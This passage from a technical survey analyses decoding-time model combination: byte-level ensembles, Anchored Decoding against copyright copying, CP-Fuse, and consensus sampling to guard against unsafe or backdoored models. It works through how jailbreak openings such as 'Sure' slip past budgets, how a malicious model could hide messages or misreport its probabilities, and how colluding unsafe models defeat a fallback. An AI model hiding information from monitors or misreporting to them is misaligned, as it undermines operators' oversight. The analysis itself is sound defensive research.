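When the models have different vocabularies, Chan and colleagues work with bytes instead of tokens, since every token spells out a sequence of bytes. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that every token-based model has a statistically equivalent byte-based one. The probability that the next byte is "S" is the sum over all the token sequences that spell out the text so far followed by "S". There are too many to check, so Chan and colleagues keep only the most likely ones, using a method from *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024).

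This avoids AlignBeam's problem of losing "Sorry" when one model splits it into "S" and "orry". The conversion is also useful for token-level methods, and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applies it to proxy tuning across vocabularies.

Combining models byte by byte instead of token by token makes the look-ahead problem worse. "Sure" and "Sorry" both start with "S", which has a probability of 0.75 under the base model and 0.60 under the safety-tuned one, so a byte-by-byte product chooses "S" 69% of the time. For the next letter, the base model gives "u" 93% and the safety-tuned model gives "o" 92%. After rescaling, "Sure" has a probability of 0.37, compared with 0.29 when the same rule works on tokens. The two words gain an unfair advantage over "I" only because they share a first letter. The whole-text product avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on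 where the text is divided.

### Accuracy and cost

Chan and colleagues tested the method on tasks whose answers a program can check, using 100 examples of each. The results below are the percentages of correct answers when the system combined two prompts for the same model, with ten particles.

| Task and model | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
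| Sorting words, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Database queries, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| Structured data (JSON), Llama 3.1 8B | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| Maths (GSM8K), Phi-4 | 15.4 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Maths (GSM8K), Qwen2.5 7B | 84.8 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

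The minimum and the product beat the average in every row. Chan and colleagues describe the gains over the better prompt as consistent except on MMLU, but Qwen lost almost 6 points on maths even with the minimum.

These gains come partly from the choice of rule and partly from combining whole texts. For Phi-4 on word sorting, the token-level product scored 26.2%, the same as the better prompt, and the whole-text version scored 28.5%, a small improvement with overlapping confidence intervals. Turning off the redrawing step changed the scores for the minimum rule by less than a point, so the weights seem to account for most of the effect. Loula and colleagues provide further support, finding that the methods that came closest to the whole-text distribution also performed best on tasks such as writing code.

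Sequential Monte Carlo is slow. On the JSON task, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per answer, compared with 1.93 seconds for a token-level combination and 4.62 seconds with ten particles. Two passes should only about double the time, so much of the token-level overhead probably comes from the implementation. Combining different models over bytes took 76 to 155 seconds per answer. Users would also have to wait for the complete answer, because a later redraw can discard any of the unfinished texts.

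Approximation quality levelled off at about 10 to 25 particles on three tasks with fairly short outputs, but long responses could need far more. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a sufficient number of particles for a chosen accuracy. This number includes the factor (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)), where T is the number of steps and ε is the error in the score that guides the search. With an error of 1%, the factor is about 370 for 100 steps and about 9 trillion for 500. This is an upper bound, so far fewer particles may be enough.

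Better token proposals would reduce the number of particles needed. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, train a simple statistical model to imitate the language model and use it to estimate which tokens can still lead to likely, valid endings. Their method needs significantly fewer particles, but they built it for fixed constraints such as database syntax, and a second language model is much harder to summarise in this way.

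### What this means for safety

None of these experiments measured safety. The prompts asked for nothing harmful, so there are no figures for attack success or over-refusal. The mathematics is still relevant to the systems in earlier sections, because the formula for a product suggests that a text stays unlikely if the safety-tuned model gives it a very low probability. The token-level version lacks this property.

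Suppose an opening is followed by 20 tokens, and the models disagree at each one as much as they do after "I". Before the final rescaling, the whole-text product cuts the combined probability of everything after that opening by a factor of about 16 million. The token-level product doesn't cut it at all, because it rescales at every step. Only a probability of exactly zero is certain to carry over from single tokens to whole texts. DExperts and GeDi also rescale at every token, so the same caution applies to their formulas.

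Switching to whole texts wouldn't necessarily make responses safer. In the two-token example, "Sure" and "I can" together have a probability of 46% under the token-level product and 45% under the whole-text product. The whole-text product lowers the probability of "I can" but raises that of "Sure", because the models make similar predictions about what comes after it. Shallow safety alignment could easily have this effect, since a safety-tuned model often goes on to comply once its response begins with "Sure".

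A model trained to recover from harmful openings, like the small model in Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, would change the result. If the base model continues "Sure" with a harmful answer 95% of the time and the safety-tuned model does so only 10% of the time, the probability of compliance is 35% when the models are combined token by token and 25% when they are combined over whole texts. The whole-text product can use differences between the models that appear later in the response, but only if the safer model still gives harmful continuations a low probability at that point.

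Anchored Decoding avoids the need for many drafts by limiting KL divergence, which does add up over tokens.

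## Anchored Decoding: a proved limit on departure from a trusted model

Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes reproduce them word for word, which is a problem if the text is under copyright. Models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text mostly avoid this, but their writing is worse and less informed. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a strong base model, which may have memorised protected books, with a weaker anchor model trained on permitted text. It limits the KL divergence of the combined distribution from the anchor's, summed over the whole response.

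### Near access-freeness

The limit follows a definition from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023). To prove infringement, a copyright holder must show that the copier had access to the work and that the copy is substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output diverges from the safe model's by at most k.

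They use two measures of divergence. The stricter one is the largest value of log(P(y)/S(y)) over all responses y, where P is the model and S the safe model. If this value is at most k, no outcome is more than e^k times as likely under P as under S. (The logarithms here are natural, so k is in nats, while Vyas and colleagues use bits.) The other measure is KL divergence, which averages the same log ratio over the model's responses. Limiting it gives a similar guarantee only if the log ratio is rarely far from its average.

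To build such a model, they split the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. They then combine the probabilities the two models give to each whole text, using either the minimum or the equal-weight product. Under the minimum, a response is at most 1/Z times as likely as under either model, where Z is the overlap between the two models' distributions. If each model outputs a different memorised text half the time and they otherwise agree, Z is 0.5 and the combined model outputs neither text.

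The guarantee is weak for some prompts because Z depends on the prompt. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) constructs a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas. Given that description, the model that stored the work outputs it with certainty, while the other model gives every text some tiny probability. The minimum of the two probabilities is then above zero only for the protected work, and rescaling raises that work's probability to 100%. The theorem still holds, but 1/Z is so large for this prompt that the bound guarantees nothing.

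### CP-Fuse

Computing these combinations over whole texts is impractical, and the token-by-token version forgets earlier disagreement, as the previous section explained. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, keep track of it. Their method, CP-Fuse, also uses two models trained on separate protected works. At each position it computes the following for each model M, and chooses the next-token distribution P that makes the larger of the two results as small as possible:

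KL(P ‖ M) + log(probability of the text so far under CP-Fuse / its probability under M)

The solution is a product of the two models' token distributions, with weights that change at every token. If the text so far is much more likely under one model, perhaps because that model has memorized it, CP-Fuse follows the other model more closely for the next token. Abad and colleagues prove that CP-Fuse then either brings the two models' expected log probabilities for the text back into balance or uses the other model alone.

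They tested this on 7-billion-parameter models deliberately overtrained until they recited their training data. On maths abstracts, the longest exact matches, averaged over the worst 5% of cases, were about 1,400 and 1,570 characters for the overtrained models. The token-by-token product still copied 342 characters from one half of the data and 163 from the other, while CP-Fuse copied 56 and 49. A model that had never seen the abstracts matched 31 to 42 characters by chance. CP-Fuse solved 47% of one set of programming problems, compared with 42% and 43% for the models alone.

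CP-Fuse doesn't let operators set how much risk to accept. It also needs two models whose training data have no protected works in common, and few operators have such a pair.

### The closest distribution within a budget

Anchored Decoding needs only one trusted model. At each token, it looks for the distribution P that is closest to the base model B while staying within a budget b of the anchor S:

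minimise KL(P ‖ B), subject to KL(P ‖ S) ≤ b

If the base model is already within the budget, the system uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the solution is the product rule from the first section, with the base model's weight w chosen so that the budget is used up exactly. A short numerical search finds w at every token. With the safety-tuned model as the anchor, the four-token example gives:

| Budget in nats | Weight on base model | "Sure" | "I" | "Sorry" | "The" |
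|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1.67 or more | 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A tenth of a nat is enough to triple the probability of "Sure", and above about half a nat, "Sure" is the most likely opening.

The operator sets an allowance of k nats per token, and unspent allowance carries over. The budget for token number t is

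b(t) = max(0, t·k − nats spent so far − debt)

To set the debt, the system subtracts the anchor's log probability from the base model's for each prompt token and averages the five largest differences. The opening of a famous novel produces a large debt because the base model assigns it a much higher probability than the anchor does. With a debt of 3 nats and k at 0.1, the first 30 tokens would come from the anchor alone. He et al. added the debt because they found that copying usually starts early in a response.

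### Why the budgets add up

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so for any response y

log(P(y)/S(y)) = Σ log(P(yₜ | text so far) / S(yₜ | text so far))

Averaging both sides over responses drawn from P turns the left side into KL(P ‖ S) for whole texts. On the right, averaging each term over the next token gives the KL divergence at that position. The whole-text divergence is therefore the expected sum of the per-token divergences, which is the chain rule. The schedule keeps the running total at or below t·k, so the whole-text divergence is at most K = k·T for responses of up to T tokens.

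The proof requires the system to sample from P. If an operator used greedy decoding with a budget of 1 nat in the example above, the response would always open with "Sure", and the actual departure from the anchor would be log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats.

### What the limit is worth

Suppose an outcome has probability q under the anchor and p under the combined system. By the data-processing inequality, sorting responses into two groups can't increase the divergence between two distributions, so

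p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K

The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million outcome can become under this limit, and under the stricter measure of Vyas and colleagues.

| Total budget in nats | Limit on KL divergence | Limit on the largest log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 20 | no limit | no limit |

The KL limit is so weak here because it is an average over responses. Raising a one-in-a-million outcome to certainty uses 13.8 nats of the budget, but raising it to one response in ten uses only about 1.1 nats if the other responses stay close to the anchor. The budget also resets with every request. If each attempt has a 9.5% chance of success, 30 attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Cohen proves an extreme case: a model can be k-near access-free for an arbitrarily small k and still let a user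 reconstruct its whole training set by querying it enough times.

A useful budget is harder to choose for long responses. With a fixed allowance per token, the total grows with length, so k = 0.1 allows 20 nats over 200 tokens and 100 nats over 1,000. Fixing the total at 10 nats leaves 0.01 nats per token in a 1,000-token response, which in the four-token example would give the base model only about a tenth of the weight.

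The limit works well against word-for-word copying, because each token of a long passage is unlikely under the anchor. Suppose the anchor gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 5%, so that reciting it with certainty would mean a KL divergence of about 600 nats. At k = 1.5 the total budget is 300 nats, and the whole-text KL limit alone would allow the system to recite the passage half the time. But the schedule is stricter, because it caps the running total in every response rather than the average across responses. The system could then give each memorised token a probability of at most about 70%, which makes the chance of reciting all 200 around 1 in 10³¹. The cap helps much less if one or two tokens decide the outcome, because unused budget carries over. After 100 tokens on which the models agree, even k = 0.1 leaves 10 nats for the next one.

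He et al. also derive a version for the stricter measure. This version caps each token's probability at e^b times the anchor's and otherwise follows the base model's proportions. In their tests, it gave a better balance between copying and fluency than the KL version, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. They kept the KL version as the default.

### Copying, quality and speed

He et al. used three base models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) and two anchors trained on openly licensed text. The anchors were Comma, with 7 billion parameters, and TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that the team trained to share Llama 3.1's vocabulary. The models continued excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and wrote biographies of 183 people.

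The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with TinyComma. "Heavy overlap" is the share of continuations that closely follow the original wording, and the next column is the average length of the longest shared run of words. A language model rated fluency from 1 to 5. The last column is the share of biographical claims that web searches supported.

| System | Total budget in nats | Heavy overlap | Longest run | Fluency | Supported claims |
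|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0 | 0% | 1.7 | 3.02 | 9% |
| k = 0.1 | 20 | 0% | 1.6 | 3.14 | 10% |
| k = 0.5 | 100 | 0% | 1.7 | 3.52 | 24% |
| k = 1.5 | 300 | 0% | 1.7 | 3.86 | 48% |
| k = 5 | 1,000 | 4.3% | 3.5 | 4.02 | 53% |
| k = 10 | 2,000 | 9.9% | 5.8 | 4.02 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 alone | – | 23.0% | 10.7 | 4.04 | 52% |
| CP-Fuse | – | 0.1% | 2.3 | 3.21 | 20% |

At k = 1.5, the combined system copied no more than TinyComma and kept most of Llama's quality, a better result than any other method tested on this pair. CP-Fuse did poorly, but it is meant to balance two models of similar ability, and He and colleagues used it here with one weak model.

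The proved limit explains little of this success. At 20 nats, where the limit would still restrict some fairly rare events, the system was hardly better than TinyComma. The paper's headline result is the best quality among settings that remove at least 75% of the avoidable copying, which for this pair is k = 5. An allowance of 5 nats per token would usually be enough to recite a memorised passage once the debt is cleared. The reduction in copying probably comes from the first few tokens, where the debt forces the system to follow the anchor. After a few different words, the base model is no longer in the middle of a memorised passage. Removing the debt made the trade-off worse, which fits this explanation.

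The other base models are a weaker test because there was little copying to remove. Without protection, heavy overlap occurred in only 3.9% of Qwen's continuations and 2.0% of Llama 4's.

A limit on departure from the anchor can also block facts that the anchor doesn't know. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, gives the example of a question about a book's plot, which a model without access to the book would rarely answer correctly. As k rose in the biography test, accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people and more slowly for obscure ones.

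With TinyComma as the anchor, each token took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone, on two GPUs. For models with different vocabularies, He and colleagues apply the same rule to bytes, using the conversion described in the previous section. With Comma as the anchor for Llama 3.1 and k set to 2 nats per byte, heavy overlap fell from 26.2% to 4.1%, while fluency (4.23) and supported claims (52%) stayed close to Llama's. With TinyComma as the anchor, the byte version took 1.5 times as long per byte as Llama alone. The first byte took 3.6 seconds because of the time needed to compute the debt, compared with 0.19 seconds without the debt and 0.14 seconds for Llama alone.

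### From copyright to harmful content

He et al. also suggest using the method to enforce safety policies, with an anchor chosen for that purpose, but they didn't test it on harmful requests. The theorem applies to any pair of models, whether or not the anchor is safe, so what it guarantees about safety depends entirely on the anchor.

There is good reason to trust the anchor on copyright, because a model that has never seen a novel is extremely unlikely to write a page of it by accident. Vyas and colleagues mention an exception, a prompt that contains the protected text and asks the model to print it. Harmful instructions are different because they have no single wording, and a model can put them together from permitted sources such as textbooks. An operator would have to show that, for every prompt, including jailbreaks, the anchor rarely gives a harmful response. If it gives one 1% of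 the time for some prompt, a total budget of 1 nat allows harmful responses to that prompt up to 36% of the time, and 4.6 nats allow them 100% of the time.

A harmful response may also require little divergence. At k = 1.5, the first token's budget is 1.5 nats if the prompt has no debt. In the four-token example, this gives "Sure" a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.70 under the base model and 0.22 under the stricter version. If the anchor's safety training is shallow, the anchor also predicts a harmful answer after "Sure", and later tokens add almost no divergence. An anchor trained to recover from harmful openings would keep diverging from the base model, so the total would add up as it does for a memorised page.

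One of He and colleagues' quality checks shows how easily the combined system can gain abilities that the anchor lacks while staying within the budget. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, TinyComma solved 1.8%, Llama 50.6% and the combined system 48.8% at k = 1.5. The combined system's gain over TinyComma makes it more useful, but by the inequality above, that gain requires only about 1.3 nats per response on average, and the budget was hundreds of times larger. The same budget would allow a similar increase in harmful code, even if the anchor could almost never write any.

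*Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) raises a related objection to near access-freeness: the definition doesn't specify how to choose the safe model. For harmful content, making that choice is most of the problem. Consensus sampling avoids relying on a single anchor by requiring agreement among several models.

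## Consensus sampling: answering only where enough models agree

Anchored Decoding is only as safe as its anchor. Consensus sampling, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) proposed in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, relies on several models instead of a single anchor. An operator runs k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without having to know which. The system returns a response only if enough of the models could plausibly have produced it, and otherwise abstains.

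The method builds on near access-freeness but targets harms that nobody can reliably find by inspecting the output, such as a vulnerability planted in a program or a secret message hidden in ordinary text. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, gives the example of a picture of a cat. A person can't say how likely they were to draw exactly that cat, but a generative model can compute the probability of any output. If one model is far more likely than the others to produce the picture, that is a warning sign even when the picture looks harmless.

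### Scoring whole responses

A model can score another model's response by reading it once and multiplying its own probabilities for the tokens. Consensus sampling uses these scores for whole responses and never merges the models' next-token distributions:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write a complete response.
2. Compute the probability of that response under all k models.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the mean of its s smallest probabilities divided by the mean of all k.
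4. If the response fails, start again. After R failed tries, abstain.

The acceptance probability is 1 if all the models assign the response the same probability. It is close to 0 if only one model assigns it a high probability, unless s equals k, in which case the system accepts every first draft.

Suppose there are three models, of which the first two are safe and the third is not, and only three possible responses to a prompt: A, B and a harmful one.

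| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of all three | Mean of two smallest | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.383 | 0.275 | 72% |
| B | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.050 | 0.316 | 0.225 | 71% |
| Harmful | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.301 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

Returning the first draft would give the harmful response 30% of the time. Consensus sampling drafts it just as often but accepts only about one in 300 of those drafts. With R = 5, the system returns A 53% of the time, B 43% and the harmful response 0.19%, and it abstains 3.1% of the time.

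This takes 1.9 complete drafts per request on average, and all three models have to score each one. Users also can't see any of the response until it is finished, because the system may still reject it.

### Why the median resists one bad model

An average fails here because the bad model gives the harmful response a probability of 90%, and a third of that carries into the result. The stricter rules from earlier sections do better, but a bad model can assign low probabilities to the good responses, and rescaling then raises the probability of the harmful one. The normalised minimum gives the harmful response a probability of 1.0% and the normalised geometric mean gives it 2.0%, although both safe models give it only 0.1%.

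The median avoids both problems. With two safe models and one bad one, the median is always in the range from the lower safe value to the higher one, whatever probability the bad model assigns. The medians in the example are 0.5, 0.399 and 0.001, so the harmful response has a probability of 0.11% after rescaling.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version for any group with a majority of safe models. They define the overlap of the safe models as the lowest probability that any of them gives a response, summed over all responses. The risk of a model or system is its probability of giving a harmful response to the prompt. For the median, this is at most

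(sum of the safe models' risks) / (overlap of the safe models)

The median for any response is at most the largest safe probability, and so at most the sum of the safe ones, which gives the numerator. The median is also at least the smallest safe probability, so the total before rescaling is at least the overlap, which gives the denominator. In the example, the bound is 0.002/0.9, or 0.22%.

There is no known way to sample efficiently from the median in general. An operator who doesn't know which models are safe also can't compute their overlap, and so can't tell when the bound is too weak to help. Consensus sampling handles both problems by giving up after R tries.

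### The bound on risk

In a single try, the algorithm drafts a response with probability equal to the mean of the k probabilities the k models assign it. It accepts the draft with probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of those probabilities divided by the mean of all k. Multiplying the two cancels the mean of all k, so the try returns the response with probability equal to the mean of its s smallest probabilities.

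Now take the s models with the lowest risk for this prompt. For any response, the mean of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the mean over these s models. Adding this up over all harmful responses shows that a single try returns a harmful response with a probability no higher than the mean risk of the s safest models. There are at most R tries, so

risk ≤ R · (mean risk of the s safest models)

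The proof holds for every prompt and every set of responses that someone might consider harmful, so the operator doesn't have to define harm. It doesn't require the models to overlap or most of them to be safe.

In the example, the bound is 0.5%, but the actual risk is 0.19%. The actual risk is the risk of a single try multiplied by the average number of tries, which is 1.9 rather than 5. Increasing R to 20 would raise the bound to 2% but the actual risk to only 0.20%, and the system would abstain about once in a million requests. But if the models rarely agree, the system uses nearly all its tries, and the risk can come close to the bound.

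The bound is useful only if the safe models' risk is very small. Kalai suggests that today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and multiplying that by 10 leaves little protection. An aligned model should be extremely unlikely to hide a particular message in its text by accident, so that risk stays very small even when multiplied by 10. For similar reasons, the method suits backdoors planted in one model better than jailbreaks that work on many models.

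The models' reported probabilities must also match the ones they actually sample from. If the third model still wrote the harmful response 90% of the time but reported a probability of 0.001 for it, the system would accept every such draft, and the overall risk would rise to 38%. Kalai and colleagues point out that an operator can check that a model's next-token probabilities add up to 1 and then use them to generate the sample. Sampling from the reported probabilities, instead of accepting finished text from the model, prevents this mismatch.

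### How often the system abstains

Let Z be the probability that a single try succeeds, which is the mean of the s smallest probabilities summed over all responses. The tries are independent, so the system abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R

Z is 0.5005 in the example, which gives the 3.1%.

If most of the models are safe, the others can't make Z arbitrarily small. With two safe models out of three, Z is at least half the overlap of the safe pair. If that overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R tries is at most 0.9^R, which is 59% for 5 tries and 12% for 20. In the example, if the third model always wrote the harmful response, the system would still abstain only 5% of the time, and its risk would be 0.21%.

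If the safe models are not a majority, the bound on risk still holds, but bad models can make the system useless. For example, with k = 2 and s = 1, the system always abstains if the bad model never produces an output the safe model could produce.

Kalai and colleagues' statement that a smaller s gives safer outputs holds for the bound on risk, but not always for the actual risk at a fixed R. If we set s to 1 in the example, the third model's low probabilities for A and B reduce Z to 0.10. The system then abstains 59% of the time. Because it makes more tries per request, its risk is 0.41%, about twice the risk with s = 2.

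They also prove that the trade-off is optimal in a worst-case sense. The worst-case ratio is the largest ratio, over all definitions of harm, of a system's risk to the mean risk of the s safest models. Any other rule either abstains more often or has a larger worst-case ratio. If another rule abstains no more often, it must give some response a higher probability than consensus sampling does. When that response is the harmful one and the s models least likely to produce it are the safe ones, the other rule has a higher risk than consensus sampling.

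### A limit on hidden messages

By the same reasoning, a bad model can hide only a limited amount of information in a response. Kalai and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure that first draws R responses from the safe models alone. The bad models then affect only which of these the system returns, or whether it abstains. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so a response can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information from the bad models.

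For R = 5, the limit is about 2.6 bits per response. A bad model writing alone could hide a 256-bit encryption key in one long response, but under consensus sampling it would need at least 100 responses. The limit doesn't cap the total across responses, so a system that answers millions of requests could still leak a lot.

### Long responses rarely overlap

The main difficulty is that two safe models rarely assign similar probabilities to the same long text. Suppose two safe models choose between two equally good words at every position. One picks the first word 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. A third model never writes anything that either of them would.

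| Length of response | Overlap of the safe models | Abstention with 5 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.80 | 8% |
| 20 tokens | 0.37 | 36% |
| 100 tokens | 0.04 | 90% |
| 500 tokens | 0.000006 | 99.998% |

Because of a harmless difference in style, the system would need about 220,000 tries to answer half of the requests at 500 tokens, and the bound on risk would grow by the same factor.

Real models may do better than this because their choices aren't independent. Kalai and colleagues note that a good model tends to keep using a punctuation convention once it appears in the text. If two models differ only in how often they start with a given convention, their overlap stays the same as the text gets longer. But Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained in the same way, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring the overlap of whole texts is itself a research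 problem. For two models, the overlap equals 1 minus their total variation distance, the subject of *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026).

Short or tightly specified answers are more promising. On a yes-or-no question, two models that mostly give the same answer have high overlap. Chemical formulas and the names of people or places may also work. For longer text, Kalai and colleagues suggest building every system in the group around the same small model, one unlikely to hide harmful content. Several large models could each give the small model a short hint, or check its finished answer. Another option is to give copies of one model different instructions.

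These suggestions reduce the independence that makes agreement meaningful. Copies of one model share any backdoor it contains, so their agreement is not evidence that the model has no backdoor. Models from different developers are less likely to share a flaw but also less likely to write the same text.

An operator can also multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at 1. The system then abstains much less often, but the bound on risk grows by a factor of 2^L, and a response can leak about L more bits. Kalai and colleagues argue that this may be acceptable in practice, because an attacker who can't see the safe models' probabilities would find it hard to exploit the looser bound.

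The method also discards excellent answers that only one model can produce. The paper describes this loss as unavoidable, since that model could also be the malicious one.

### Tests on fine-tuned models

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify what a user's request is for, and trained each copy on either harmful or harmless medical advice. They then combined four copies at a time, with up to 20 tries per request.

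| Harmful and harmless models | Assumed safe (s) | Classifications returned | Medical answers returned | Harmful medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 326 of 360 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 321 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 325 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 360 of 360 | 78 of 80 | 1 |

The difference between the two tasks fits the theory. With s = 1, every model, including the harmful ones, had to assign a response a reasonably high probability for the system to return it. The system still returned about 90% of the classifications because they were short and had a fixed format, but it returned almost no free-form medical advice.

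Setting s to 3 nearly eliminated abstention when three models were harmless. A randomly chosen model from this group would have given harmful advice about 15% of the time, compared with one response in 80 for consensus sampling. The theorem doesn't explain this low rate, because the three harmless models gave harmful advice 4.2% of the time on average, which makes the bound 83% with 20 tries. The overlap was also probably unusually high, since these three models had the same training data and differed only in random seeds.

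Choosing s requires knowing how many models are safe. Narang and colleagues did not run consensus sampling with s = 3 on the other two groups, but they tested a token-by-token rule that needs the support of three models out of four. Of 80 answers, 1 was harmful with one harmful model in the group, 13 with two and 36 with three.

In another test, they trained two models to end every response with a joke. One model also opened every response with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, even with 64 tries for each, because neither model would write the other's opening. The token-by-token minimum kept the joke in 305 of 320 responses and never produced either opening. This method can drop a disputed word and continue, while consensus sampling has to reject the whole response. But the token-by-token minimum has no comparable bound on the risk of a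 whole response.

Another of their token-level rules starts from the base model that the fine-tuned models share. It changes a token's probability only if fine-tuning moved it in the same direction in every model, and then only by the smallest of those changes. With two fine-tuned models, the result is the median of the base model's probability and the two fine-tuned models' probabilities. They recommend this rule when suppressing unwanted behaviour matters more than keeping useful behaviour. On the three groups of medical models, a version of it gave 3, 4 and 3 harmful answers in 80, compared with 8, 13 and 13 for the minimum.

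The base model gave only 1 harmful answer in 80, so falling back on it was safe here. The rule would be less useful if the base model were the source of the harm.

Narang and colleagues also compared the median with the minimum on two models they could access only through an API. They used system prompts to give each copy of a model a mild preference for a different animal. On Kimi K2.6, the two copies named their animals 34 and 41 percentage points more often than the base model did. The median cut this excess to 1.5 points and abstained 0.5% of the time, while the minimum cut it to 5.1 points and abstained 22% of the time. The abstentions occurred because the API returned only a short list of likely tokens for each copy, and the lists sometimes had no tokens in common.

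Running several models for every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a single new model on each combined system's responses. For the medical groups, the new models gave 4, 3 and 2 harmful answers out of 80 each, about the same as the systems they learned from.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that never abstains. The algorithm makes the same R tries but keeps the rejected responses. If every try fails, it takes the s rejected responses with the highest acceptance probabilities (or all of them, if there are fewer than s). For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models gave it, and it returns the response with the highest sum.

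The new bound is

risk ≤ R · (mean risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where ρ is the probability that this fallback returns a harmful response. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the second term as negligible for large R. But (1 − Z)^R is exactly how often the original method abstains. The term is therefore sure to be negligible only when the original method almost never abstains, and in that case there is little to fix. If the original method would abstain on 75% of requests, the second term can be as high as 75%, since nothing in the proof keeps ρ below 1.

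In the three-response example, the fallback handles the 3.1% of requests on which the original method abstains. Harmful drafts make up 30% of all drafts but 60% of the rejected ones, because the system rejects nearly all of them. If repeated drafts count separately, the fallback returns the harmful response about a third of the time, and the overall risk rises from 0.19% to 1.2%, above the original bound of 0.5%.

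A bad model can do much more damage when the safe models barely overlap. Suppose each safe model has a risk of 0.1%, and the bad model produces only the first safe model's rare harmful responses, in the same relative proportions. The first safe model then gives these responses a thousandth of the bad model's probability, which is still far more than the safe models give each other's responses. The harmful drafts therefore have the highest acceptance probabilities among the rejected ones. With five tries, at least two drafts are harmful 54% of the time, and they then fill both places on the shortlist. Reliable Consensus Sampling would return a harmful response more than half the time, while the original method would almost always abstain and keep the risk below 0.5%.

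The last step of the fallback doesn't help, because it ranks the shortlist by the k − s largest probabilities. Up to k − s models can be bad, so all the probabilities used in the ranking may come from bad models.

The published experiments used probabilities from three Qwen models on HarmBench and AdvBench to represent the safe models, and altered versions of those probabilities to represent the unsafe ones. The main measure, the "safe rate", is the share of requests whose final response came from a safe model. The table adds the share whose response came from an unsafe model, calculated as 100% minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

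| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority unsafe | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Minority unsafe | Reliable | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Original | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

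Most of the increase in safe rate in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* comes from the reliable version answering requests on which the original method abstained. The paper presents the increase as a large gain in safety, but in every setting the reliable version also returned more responses from unsafe models, about twice as many when the unsafe models were a minority or colluded.

Counting only the requests that each method answered, 68% of the reliable version's responses came from safe models when the unsafe models colluded, compared with about 9% for the original. But this safe rate measures which model produced a response, not whether the response was harmful. It counts a harmless response from an unsafe model as a failure, even though consensus sampling can safely accept that response if the safe models would also have produced it.

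## What holds when the attacker knows the rule

In consensus sampling, the adversary can be one of the models. For the other systems it is usually a user who writes prompts, and nearly all the results so far come from prompts written without the defence in mind. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs inputs against it. How much this knowledge helps depends on what else the attacker has.

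Some attackers know only the composition rule, perhaps from a published paper, and can send requests to the finished system. Others also have the weights of the base model and its helper models, which is realistic whenever an operator builds the system from public models. In both cases, the system still applies the rule to every token of the response.

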